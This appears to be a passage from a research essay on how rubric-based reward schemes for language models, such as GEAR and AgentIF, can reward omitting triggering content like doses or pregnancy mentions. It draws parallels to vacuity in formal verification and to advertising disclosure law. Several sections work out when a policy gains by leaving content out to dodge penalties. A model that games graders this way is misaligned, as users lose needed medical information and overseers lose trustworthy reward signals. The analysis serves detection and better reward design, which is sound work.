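A vacuous pass involves no mistake by the judge, so even a perfect judge would give one. Vacuous credit is a judge's error about a criterion that did apply.

One answer can get full marks on both criteria without giving the user a dose. Suppose a policy writes, "The right amount of ibuprofen depends on your age and health, so follow the label and ask a pharmacist." This passes the warnings rule because it gives no dose. A lenient judge might also credit it under "states the usual adult dose" because it discusses how much to take. Correcting the judge would remove the credit for the dose, but the answer would still pass the warnings rule until someone rewrote the rule.

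### Capping credit by what the answer contains

Fan and Yoon's remedy asks the judge for three scores on each criterion, from 0 to 1. *Satisfaction* is how well the answer meets the requirement, *coverage* is whether the required content is there, and *support* is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion then earns whichever score is lowest:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

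An answer that gives no dose should get zero for coverage, even if it seems to satisfy the criterion well. If it gives the wrong dose, it can still score well on coverage but should fail on satisfaction.

The same model gives all three scores, so it could make the same mistake on coverage. As a separate check, a second part of the reward has a small language model answer multiple-choice questions about facts that the policy's answer should contain, reading only that answer. Fan and Yoon removed training questions that the small model could get right without seeing the policy's answer. For ibuprofen, a question could ask for the usual adult dose. The developer could also use that question to track the trigger rate without relying on the training judge.

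The method also rewrites ambiguous criteria during training. A remark about regional differences can satisfy "considers the patient's location", while "asks for the patient's location" makes it easier to see when a response never asked. A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers.

When Fan and Yoon removed the coverage and support checks but kept the rest of the method, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard fell by 1.22 points from the full method's 13.02. A related model's score on questions about dental X-rays fell by 2.59 points. They trained each configuration only once, so part of these differences could be chance. They also didn't repeat the deletion test with the new scoring, so it's unclear how much vacuous credit the new scoring removes.

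The cap also can't prevent a vacuous pass. For a penalty such as "gives dosages without warnings", the three scores measure how well the answer avoids the fault, and an answer that gives no dose avoids it completely. The cap can still reduce trigger avoidance indirectly, by making the judge withhold credit for the missing dose.

### Harm from what medical answers leave out

Omissions account for most of the severe errors in one large test of medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm that could come from taking an inappropriate one or omitting an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

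Depending on the model, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A test that counted only harmful statements would still rate a model that recommended nothing as perfectly safe.

These figures don't measure how often patients come to harm. The cases came from doctors who wanted a full consultation, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. But the general-purpose models did better when prompts encouraged complete advice, so they could have included some of the missing content.

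Other studies count omissions without rating their harm. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omissions outnumbered errors for 29 of 30 models, but the balance depended heavily on the task. Models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong when planning a patient's initial tests, but omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong when staging a cancer. In *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, missing key points were the most common type of error, making up 39.7% of the 11,909 errors.

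Models sometimes leave out specific content and give generic advice instead. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* describes a chatbot that advised consulting a doctor but gave no survival figures by stage. A judge prone to giving vacuous credit might accept that advice as an answer about survival.

A high omission rate doesn't show that a model learned to avoid rules. These studies tested finished models, and a model may leave something out because it doesn't know it or because it keeps its answers short. Even after the training that rewarded added content and nearly tripled the length of its answers, Mahmoud and colleagues' model missed about two-thirds of the weighted credit for specific facts.

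Comparing different kinds of content within the same answers is more informative. Gringras listed the important actions in each medical scenario and marked the ones likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a schedule for tapering a drug. On a subset of the scenarios, five models covered 68.9% of the marked actions when a patient asked and 82.0% when a doctor did. They covered 71.2% and 72.9% of the other actions. A general lack of knowledge or a habit of brevity would probably have affected both kinds of action, so the models seem to have left out the sensitive content selectively. A developer who suspects trigger avoidance could check whether training reduces how often a model gives doses more than it reduces equally useful facts that don't require a warning.

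## Grading schemes that switch criteria on and off

Most rubrics state a condition inside the text of a criterion and leave the judge to work out whether it applies. Two systems handle the condition separately. AgentIF, Qi and colleagues' benchmark, checks the condition first and skips the rule if it doesn't hold. GEAR, Lv and colleagues' method for computing rewards, reduces the weight of one criterion when an answer fails another. Both keep a rule from counting against answers it doesn't apply to. They also let a model avoid a rule by leaving out the content that switches it on, and neither set of published results includes the counts needed to tell whether models do this.

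### A benchmark that skips rules that don't apply

AgentIF contains 707 instructions from 50 real applications of AI agents, with about 12 rules per instruction. A rule's condition can depend on the user's input or on the model's own output. Qi and colleagues give the example "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". A model can comply by using the word or by keeping its answer to 100 words or fewer.

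Before grading, GPT-4o splits each conditional rule into a standalone requirement and a yes-or-no question about the condition. Here the requirement would be to include the keyword, and the question would be whether the output exceeds 100 words. If the answer is no, AgentIF leaves the rule out of the score.

All 15 models in the 2025 tests followed conditional rules less often than plain ones. These are four of the results:

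| Model | Plain rules followed | Conditional rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The researchers suspected that models often misjudge whether a condition holds. To test this, they took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the conditions so that the rules always applied, and reran the models. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, which suggests that it could follow the rule but hadn't recognized that the rule applied.

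Newer models no longer show such a gap. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 frontier models as coding agents. The models followed 79.7% of conditional rules and 76.0% of plain commands. The two benchmarks use different tasks and rules, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress, but difficulty with conditions is not a fixed weakness of language models.

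### Why the success rate can't reveal avoidance

Suppose 100 prompts each need an answer of more than 100 words. One model writes 100 long answers and includes the keyword in 60 of them. Another writes 20 long answers, 18 of which include the keyword, and 80 that are too short to be useful. AgentIF would give the first model 60% for this rule and the second 90%, even though the first wrote 60 long answers with the keyword and the second wrote only 18.

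The low scores on conditional rules aren't evidence of avoidance either. A model can break a conditional rule only after triggering it, so every failure in the table is a case where the model didn't avoid the rule.

The published averages allow a rough check on whether some models triggered more conditional rules than others. Each overall score is an average of the scores on plain rules, conditional rules and rules implied by examples, weighted by how many rules of each kind AgentIF graded. A calculation from those figures shows that one set of weights, with conditional rules at about 9% of the total, reproduces all 15 overall scores to within 0.3 points. The models therefore probably triggered similar numbers of conditional rules. But this check wouldn't detect avoidance common to all the models, and it can't separate conditions on the output from conditions on the input, which the model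 doesn't control. Qi and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing the answers to the yes-or-no questions, which the grading process already produces.

Harness-IF partly fixes the comparison. One kind of rule in its library requires validation when a configuration changes, so an agent that leaves the configuration alone never has to validate anything. The benchmark marked 2,320 of its 40,104 verdicts as "no opportunity" and excluded them. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases in which all 12 models had clearly passed or failed, which kept 72.7% of the cases. This compares every model on the same set of rules, but it discards every case in which any model avoided the rule.

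Two of the benchmark's other adjustments could hide avoidance. If an agent fails to produce a file that many rules depend on, the benchmark counts one failure and marks the other rules as "no opportunity". For example, an agent might pass 16 of 20 unrelated rules but be able to pass only 5 of 10 rules about a test file. It would score 21 out of 30 (70%) if it wrote the file, but 16 out of 21 (76%) if it skipped it. If at least half the agents fail to produce something that a rule needs, the benchmark treats the rule as untestable and drops it. This is a sensible precaution against badly designed tasks, but it would also remove a rule that most agents avoided.

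### How GEAR links criteria

GEAR is a training reward, so how it treats conditions can change what a policy learns. Lv and colleagues designed it to correct *false credit propagation*, their term for when a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that would justify them is missing.

Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and draws links between criteria. Each link runs from a *parent* criterion to a *child* that depends on it. There are three kinds, and the instructions for drawing them include these examples:

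| Kind of link | Parent | Child | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a likely muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that a potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions the patient is pregnant | Incorrectly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy | 0 |

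The *retention factor* is the share of the child's score that remains when the parent is absent. For example, a remark about warm compresses keeps 60% of its credit if the answer never suggests a muscle strain. An *activation edge* has a retention factor of zero, so it turns the child off when the parent is absent.

During training, a judge gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer does what the criterion describes. For a negative criterion, a high score means that the fault is present. GEAR then works through the links from parents to children and computes an adjusted score:

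$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the retention factor of the link from $j$ to $i$. A criterion without parents keeps its original score. If a child scores 0.9 and its only parent scores 0.8, the adjusted score is 0.83 for a weak prerequisite, 0.76 for a strong one and 0.72 for an activation edge. If the parent scores 0, the adjusted scores fall to 0.54, 0.18 and 0.

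The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The links add no points for the parent, which is worth only its own weight. That weight matters a great deal for avoidance.

Lv and colleagues compare GEAR with *hard gating*, which uses the same links but turns each child fully on or off according to a yes-or-no verdict on the parent. GEAR uses *soft gating*, in which an uncertain parent only partly reduces the child's score. The difference matters most when the judge is unsure. If the judge gives the parent 0.45, hard gating might cancel the child's score, while an activation edge in GEAR would keep 45% of it.

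### The case for gating

If the penalty for a missing medical disclaimer applied to every answer, a policy could learn to add pointless disclaimers or to stop writing answers that don't need them. Lv and colleagues argue that better judging can't solve this, because the judge may correctly find that the disclaimer is missing from an answer that shouldn't be penalized for it.

Their results support the argument. They trained two small models with GRPO on HealthBench, on WritingBench (long-form writing) and on PLawBench (legal case analysis). The training runs differed only in how criterion scores were converted into a reward. The figures below are averages across the three benchmarks and three runs.

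| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum, no links | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gain depended on which criteria were linked. When the researchers kept the number and kinds of links but connected criteria at random, Qwen's score fell to 65.6, slightly below its score with the flat sum. Reducing the influence of some criteria therefore doesn't alone explain the gain.

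Hard gating did worse than no gating, even with the right links. The researchers suggest that its yes-or-no verdicts threw away valid partial credit whenever the judge made a mistake. They also measured this directly with two metrics. *Leakage* is the average weight that a child still carries when the judge finds the child but not its parent, as a share of the rubric's positive points. *Preservation* is the share of a child's score that survives when the judge finds both.

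| Method | Leakage | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.0922 | 1.00 |
| Hard gating | 0 | 0.19 |
| GEAR | 0.0032 | 0.27 |

GEAR removed 96.5% of the leakage, but it also removed almost three-quarters of the credit and penalties that should have counted. The formula would preserve at least half with a single parent at the top of the graph, so much of this loss must come from other parents or from links further up. On 300 cases that people labeled, GEAR preserved 65% of what should have counted, compared with 23% for hard gating.

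### Leaving out a pregnancy

The activation edge in the instructions for drawing links shows how gating can reward an omission. Suppose a pregnant user asks what to take for a painful condition. The rubric gives 3 points for mentioning the pregnancy and deducts 8 for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. These weights are invented for illustration. With an accurate judge, the two criteria contribute:

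| Answer | Flat sum | With the activation edge |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the pregnancy, avoids the drug | +3 | +3 |
| Mentions the pregnancy, recommends the drug | −5 | −5 |
| Recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy | −8 | 0 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 |

The flat sum gives its lowest score to an answer that ignores the pregnancy and recommends the unsafe drug. With the activation edge, the same answer scores 5 points more than one that mentions the pregnancy and also recommends the drug, and it ties with an answer that does no harm.

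The best answer still mentions the pregnancy and avoids the drug, so a policy that can do this reliably gains nothing by leaving the pregnancy out. The problem arises when the policy often recommends the drug. Suppose five of eight sampled answers recommend it without mentioning the pregnancy, two mention the pregnancy and recommend it anyway, and one mentions the pregnancy and avoids it. With the activation edge, the average is −0.875, so GRPO makes the five answers that omit the pregnancy more likely, whereas under the flat sum the average is −5.875 and GRPO makes them less likely.

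This happens because the condition checks the answer when it should check the user's message. The drug is dangerous because the patient is pregnant, and the user has already established that, but the edge makes the penalty depend on whether the answer mentions the pregnancy. The HealthBench judge receives the whole conversation but is instructed to grade the last response. In the disclaimer example, a condition on the answer makes more sense because the answer creates the need for a disclaimer by giving clinical advice.

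This pregnancy link is an example for the model that draws the graph, and Lv and colleagues don't say how many links like it their rubrics contained. HealthBench rubrics averaged 10.92 links of all kinds. Two people checked 180 links across the benchmarks and judged 91.7% of them valid. They were checking whether one criterion really depends on another, a test the pregnancy link might well have passed.

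### When the parent's weight is enough

Let the parent earn $w$ points and the child cost $k$. If the policy recommends the unsafe drug with probability $e$ whether or not it mentions the pregnancy, mentioning it earns $w - ke$ on average. Without the mention, the penalty keeps only its retention factor $\lambda$, and the answer earns $-\lambda k e$. Mentioning the pregnancy therefore pays when

$$w > (1-\lambda)\,k\,e$$

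For an activation edge, $\lambda$ is 0 and the condition is $w > ke$. This is the same as the dosage calculation, with the parent's weight as the credit for the trigger and $e$ as the chance of failing the obligation. If $w$ is 3 and $k$ is 8, mentioning the pregnancy raises a policy's score on average only if the policy recommends the drug less than 37.5% of the time.

The other kinds of link leave part of the penalty in place, which weakens the incentive to leave content out. The last column assumes that the policy always recommends the drug.

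| Link | Score for recommending the drug silently | Parent weight above which mentioning pays |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 8 |
| Strong prerequisite | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Weak prerequisite | −4.8 | 3.2 |
| None (flat sum) | −8 | 0 |

An author could offset the activation edge by giving the parent more than 8 points. But if mentioning the pregnancy earns 9 points, an answer that mentions it and then recommends the unsafe drug scores +1, which is higher than the 0 for an answer that does neither. Authors may instead, quite reasonably, give the parent very few points, since GEAR's instructions describe an activation criterion as one whose main role is to decide whether another criterion applies. If the parent is worth no points, any chance of the penalty makes the expected score for mentioning the pregnancy lower than the score for leaving it out.

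GEAR also allows an activation edge to lead to a bonus. Triggering the parent criterion then unlocks extra credit, so the incentive reverses and the policy may trigger it too often.

A gate can also penalize omission heavily if it applies to the right criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If the dosage were essential, an answer that left it out would get zero, however well it did on the other criteria. But a policy that rarely meets every essential criterion would get zero for nearly all its samples and learn very little from them.

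### Errors by the judge

A gate is only as reliable as the judge's score for the parent. GEAR used Qwen3-8B as the judge in training and Qwen3-32B in the main evaluation. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared both models with human labels on a range of instructions. Their F1 scores for detecting broken rules were 0.28 and 0.34, compared with 0.74 for people. Judges in general also did worse on rules that select a requirement according to a condition than on single rules. The results suggest that GEAR's judges often mark criteria as met when they aren't, although the comparison didn't use medical rubrics.

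Fan and Yoon found this kind of credit throughout training, and in their runs the reward rose even as answers met less of the rubric according to stronger judges. In the pregnancy example, a lenient judge would reduce the advantage of leaving out the pregnancy but not reverse it. If the judge gives a score of 0.5 for mentioning the pregnancy to a recommendation that never mentions it, that recommendation earns half of −5, or −2.5, which is still better than the −5 for an answer that does mention it.

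Lv and colleagues also evaluated the trained models with each benchmark's own grading method, including GPT-4.1 for HealthBench. GEAR still beat the flat sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points, so the overall gain doesn't depend on the weak judges. These evaluations are only weak evidence of how well the judge scored the parents during training.

### Writing the condition into the criterion

A rubric author could skip the graph and write each condition into the text of its criterion. Lv and colleagues tested this by adding the same conditions to the child criteria and using a flat sum. The average across both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, a little over half of the improvement from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

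They attribute the rest to judging the parent and child separately. This is plausible because a judge reading a rewritten criterion must decide in one verdict both whether the condition holds and whether the answer meets the requirement, and a mistake about either can change the result.

Rewriting the rule doesn't remove the incentive to avoid the condition. "If the answer mentions that the patient is pregnant, deduct 8 points for an unsafe drug" gives the same scores of −5 and 0 as the activation edge. The experiment compares two ways of applying a condition that the policy can control, so it can't show what would happen if the condition depended on the user's message instead.

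### No count of triggers

Lv and colleagues do not report how often answers contained the triggers, such as a mention of pregnancy, before and after training. Readers therefore cannot tell from GEAR's gains whether the model learned to leave triggers out.

The higher HealthBench scores are weak evidence against widespread harm. Under the benchmark's scoring, which has no links between criteria, an answer loses 3 points for leaving out the pregnancy and still loses the full 8 for the unsafe drug. If GEAR had taught the policy to make such omissions often, the score should have been lower. But the average HealthBench rubric has more than 11 criteria, and gains on the others could easily offset a few omissions.

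The leakage measure can't detect this loophole. When an answer recommends the unsafe drug without mentioning the pregnancy, the judge finds that the child criterion is met but its parent is not. The measure then counts the flat sum's 8-point deduction as leakage and GEAR's zero deduction as correct.

The experiments also don't show whether a softer activation edge would work better. The researchers varied the strength of the gating by raising every retention factor to a power. Qwen's average peaked at 72.6 with the default setting and fell to 70.7 at half that strength and 68.0 at four times it. But zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so every version that used links still switched off the children of activation edges completely.

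A developer using GEAR could estimate the trigger rate from data the method already produces. Each training step scores every parent, so the developer could take prompts where the user is pregnant and compare the average score for "mentions the patient is pregnant" between a GEAR run and a flat-sum run. The developer could also have a stronger judge check a sample.

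## Request-and-response rules in software verification

Engineers who check chips and control software against formal rules ran into the same problem long before developers trained language models on rubrics. One standard rule requires an acknowledgement after every request, so a system with no requests satisfies it. Engineers have since developed ways to detect when a rule is satisfied only because its condition never occurs, and some ways to prevent this when an algorithm designs the system.

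### A rule that a silent system satisfies

In *model checking*, a program examines a mathematical model of a system to find out whether every possible run obeys a rule. Engineers write the rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the request rule as an example. In a common notation, it is

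$$\mathsf{G}(req \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,ack)$$

Here $req$ is true at any step where a request occurs, and $ack$ at any step where an acknowledgement occurs. The arrow is the "if, then" of textbook logic. $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or at some later step", and $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step". So whenever a request occurs, an acknowledgement must occur at that step or later.

If a mistake in the model prevents requests from ever arising, the "if" part of the rule, or *antecedent*, is false at every step, and the model passes. Engineers call this *antecedent failure*. Passing this way doesn't show whether the system would acknowledge a request. *Vacuity* is the broader term for any case where a system satisfies a rule and part of the rule makes no difference to the result.

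The rule itself can also be wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize a requirement that a car exceed a speed of 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and then stay above it for 20 seconds. One respondent wrote that, at some point in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, it stays there for the next 20. Any car that is at or below 100 at some point in those 30 seconds passes, even a parked one, because the "if" condition is false at that point. A car that is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds also passes, so no car can fail. The respondent had written "if" where the requirement needed "and". A rubric author makes a similar mistake by writing only "if the answer gives dosages, it must include warnings" when the answer should give a dose with warnings.

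### Detecting vacuous passes

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues reported that about 20% of rules typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the design's environment. The figure comes from experience on industrial projects rather than a controlled count, but it suggests that vacuous passes were routine.

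Most detection tools make the rule stricter and check whether the system still passes. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, describe the version that most commercial tools use, which replaces one part of the formula at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy. The request rule has two such replacements:

| Replacement | Stricter rule | What it means if the system still passes |
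|---|---|---|
| $ack$ becomes false | No request ever occurs | The system never had to acknowledge anything |
| $req$ becomes true | Acknowledgements never stop coming | Acknowledgements don't depend on requests |

A run that breaks the stricter rule while obeying the original is an *interesting witness*, because it shows that the replaced part matters.

The same replacements turn the dosage rule into "no answer gives a dosage" and "every answer includes warnings". A policy that satisfies the first never triggers the original rule, and one that satisfies the second includes warnings whether or not they are needed. A single dosage in 10,000 answers would break the first stricter rule, so a policy could pass this test for vacuity while withholding nearly every dosage. A developer would therefore still need the trigger rate.

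Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users often find vacuity results highly informative but sometimes see them as meaningless. For example, if a product never uses one of a chip's ports, the absence of requests on that port is expected. Similarly, a language model's response is expected to leave out a dose when the prompt doesn't call for one.

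### When an algorithm designs the system

In *reactive synthesis*, the engineer writes only the rules, and an algorithm constructs a system that obeys them for every possible input. This is closer to training a policy, because the algorithm may choose any system that satisfies the rules, including one the engineer would reject.

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes an *arbiter*, which controls access to a resource that two processes share. The rules require it to grant every request eventually and never to grant both processes access at once. An arbiter that waits for requests and answers them satisfies these rules, but so does one that ignores requests and alternates between the two processes forever. A synthesis tool reports when no system can satisfy a set of rules, but if the rules are too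 weak, it returns a system without warning.

Bloem and colleagues' tool returned an alternating arbiter for these rules because that was the smallest system that satisfied them. A silent arbiter would not have satisfied them, since requests are inputs and the arbiter can't stop them from arriving. The alternating arbiter shows the other kind of vacuity, in which the response comes regardless of the request, much as a policy might append the same warnings to every answer.

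### Forcing the environment to break an assumption

Engineers often add assumptions about a system's surroundings, called its *environment*. The rule then becomes "if the assumptions hold, the system must meet its guarantees". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

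They show how a synthesized system could do the same. Let $r$ be a request and $g$ a grant:

$$\big(\mathsf{GF}\,r \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg r\,\mathsf{W}\,g))\big) \;\rightarrow\; \mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,g)$$

$\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". $\neg r\,\mathsf{W}\,g$ means that no request occurs until a grant does, and that if no grant comes, no further request occurs. The formula's two assumptions are therefore that requests never stop coming and that the environment doesn't repeat a request before receiving a grant. Its guarantee is that a grant follows each request at the next step.

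Suppose the system never grants anything:

1. The environment makes its first request.
2. No grant follows at the next step, so the system has broken its guarantee.
3. If the environment waits forever for a grant, requests stop coming, which breaks the first assumption. If it asks again, it breaks the second.

One of the assumptions fails either way, so the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true. The system therefore satisfies its specification without doing anything useful. If the environment never makes a request, the first assumption fails regardless of what the system does.

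The system here influences what the environment can do next, even though it doesn't control the requests. A chatbot trained on whole conversations could avoid a grading rule in a similar way, because an early answer might discourage the user from asking about dosages. This is an inference from the example, and it matters only if training rewards span several turns.

One established method closes this loophole by requiring the system to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. The system above fails this requirement because it withholds a grant before the environment has violated any assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole returns if the guarantee requires a grant "eventually" instead of "at the next step", because a system that never grants anything never reaches a step at which it has broken that guarantee.

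### Goals beyond correctness

Standard synthesis ensures only that the system meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold, a goal that Bloem and colleagues call *Be Correct*. They propose three more:

- ***Don't be Lazy***: meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. If an air traffic system assumes fewer than 100 arriving planes, it shouldn't stop serving all of them when there are more.
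- ***Never Give Up***: if the system can't ensure success in the worst case, it should still try, because the worst case may not happen. The same system might handle many more planes if they don't all declare an emergency at once.
- ***Cooperate***: allow or help the environment to fulfill the assumptions, and don't force it to break them.

The researchers illustrate these goals by assigning different values to the four possible outcomes. The numbers indicate only the order of preference within each column.

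| Outcome | Standard | Not lazy | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions broken, guarantees met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions broken, guarantees not met | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees not met | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the standard column, a system that grants nothing ties with an ideal one. The second column breaks the tie in favor of granting requests. But a system that often failed to meet its guarantees could still gain by making the assumptions fail, since the third row outranks the fourth. Likewise, a policy whose warnings often fail does better by leaving out the dose. The cooperative column removes this incentive by reversing those two rows, so that a failed attempt ranks above sabotage.

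For dosages, the reversal would rank a dose without warnings above an answer with neither. In the payoffs for the dosage rule, this requires $v > c + w$, so the credit for the dose must exceed the sum of what the warnings subtract from the payoff and the penalty for failing. Many rubric authors would reasonably refuse this ranking for a dangerous drug. They would then have to accept that a policy that writes poor enough warnings gains by omitting the dose, and work on improving the warnings.

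Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches to synthesis and found that none met all four goals. They doubted that one perfect solution exists, because the right behavior may depend on the application.

### Requiring runs that exercise the rule

The method in *Vacuity in synthesis* adds a demand for interesting witnesses. For a system $M$ and a rule $\varphi$, it requires

$$M \models \mathsf{A}\varphi \quad\text{and, for every part } \psi \text{ of } \varphi,\quad M \models \mathsf{E}\,\neg\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot]$$

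The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", $\mathsf{A}$ means "in every run" and $\mathsf{E}$ means "in at least one run". Replacing $\psi$ gives the stricter rule $\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot]$, as in the table for the request rule. Every run must obey the original rule, and at least one run must break each stricter version. The alternating arbiter fails because, in every run, it keeps granting access to a process that isn't requesting it.

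One such run is a weak requirement, so the tool can search for a system that keeps all the interesting runs of the last one and adds more. Bloem and colleagues tested this by taking complete rules for three small arbiters and deleting some, such as the rules against unnecessary grants. After one to four rounds, the tool produced systems that satisfied even the deleted rules. Three small cases can't establish how often this would work, and the researchers say it isn't guaranteed. For some rules the search can continue indefinitely, because a larger system can always be less vacuous.

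The extra demand applies to the system's whole set of runs, so no rule about a single run can express it. A rubric has the same limitation because it grades one answer at a time. It can require a dose in the answer to a particular prompt, but not in some reasonable share of a policy's answers. A developer who wants that must reward the dose on suitable prompts or track the trigger rate.

### An agent that can avoid the trigger

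The closest match to trigger avoidance comes from reinforcement learning with temporal-logic rules. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent visits a square labeled "act", it must later visit one labeled "reset". Bacchiani draws two successful paths of eight moves each. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act" altogether. Both satisfy the rule and earn the same reward, so neither measure distinguishes them. The example shows that a vacuous solution exists, but not that a learner would prefer it.

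To distinguish such policies, Bacchiani calculates a *vacuity score*:

$$V = 1 - \Pr(\text{the obligation was needed} \mid \text{the run satisfied the rule})$$

A successful run needed the reset if it would have failed had "reset" been impossible. If 30 of 200 successful runs needed the reset, $V$, the share that did not, is 0.85. Bacchiani also calculates the lowest $V$ that any equally successful policy could achieve, because the environment may make vacuity unavoidable. This minimum would be less useful for a language model, which could lower its $V$ by adding a dose to every answer.

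Bacchiani's analysis also complicates the obvious test for whether a rule caused an omission, which is to weaken the rule and train again. The original and weakened rules can share a best solution, so the two runs may differ only because they happened to reach different tied solutions. For instance, if a dose earns no credit and warnings carry no penalty, omitting both gets the top score with or without the dosage rule. A developer who compares one run with the rule and one without it could mistake a chance difference for an effect of the rule, or see no difference because both models stopped giving doses.

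### Differences from training a language model

Unlike the grid agent and the language model, an arbiter doesn't directly control whether its rule is triggered. It has to avoid the rule indirectly, for example by forcing its environment to break an assumption. A language model can avoid its rule more easily because it only has to leave out a number.

The language model is less exposed than a synthesis algorithm in another respect. A synthesis algorithm searches for any system that satisfies the rules, so it can return an empty solution that ties with a useful one, and may even favor the empty one because it is smaller. GRPO doesn't push the model toward an answer that only ties with the rest of its group, so the reward gives a model that already states doses no reason to stop. Unlike an exact search, though, GRPO can get stuck on omission when a better answer exists, as in the example with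 eight sampled answers.

Synthesis also has no counterpart to the penalty $w(1-q)$, the average loss from attempted warnings that fail. A standard synthesis algorithm either finds a system that obeys the rules in every run or reports that none exists, so a request-and-response system never skips requests because its acknowledgements are unreliable. A policy might leave out the dose because its warnings sometimes fail, but raising the credit for the dose can counter this, a remedy that a weighted reward allows and a true-or-false formula doesn't.

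## Advertising laws that attach disclosures to specific claims

US advertising law has contained response-triggered rules since the 1960s, so there is a record of how businesses react to them. A lender that advertises a monthly payment must also state the interest rate, and a drug company that tells television viewers what its drug treats must also tell them about the risks. Either can avoid the duty by leaving out the claim that triggers it. Many lenders did so when the credit rules took effect in 1969. Drug companies mostly stayed off television until 1997, when the regulator explained how they could meet their duty in far less airtime.

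### Terms that trigger a disclosure

The Truth in Lending Act took effect in July 1969, and Regulation Z contains its detailed rules. The Federal Trade Commission staff manual *How to Advertise Consumer Credit & Lease Terms* gives an example of what a car dealer could print before the Act: "'63 Chevy, only $30 per month." Readers couldn't tell whether that was a bargain without knowing the down payment, the number of payments and the interest rate.

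The Act doesn't force advertisers to state any credit terms. For credit over a fixed period, such as a car loan or a mortgage, four kinds of statement trigger further disclosures:

- the amount of the down payment
- the number of payments or the time to repay
- the amount of any payment
- the dollar amount of any finance charge

An advertisement that states any of these must also give the down payment, the repayment terms and the *annual percentage rate* (APR), the yearly cost of the credit as a percentage. These disclosures can be short, and the manual's sample for a car lists only 5% down, 5.9% APR and 48 monthly payments of $224.95.

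A vaguer advertisement owes nothing. These pairs come from the manual's lists:

| Triggers the disclosures | Doesn't trigger them |
|---|---|
| "$210.95 per month" | "Easy monthly payments" |
| "48 months to pay" | "Take years to pay" |
| "$1000 down" | "Low downpayment accepted" |
| "Less than $1200 interest" | "Financing available" |

According to the manual, more specific statements are more likely to trigger disclosures, so the burden of the rule falls on the advertisements that give readers the most information.

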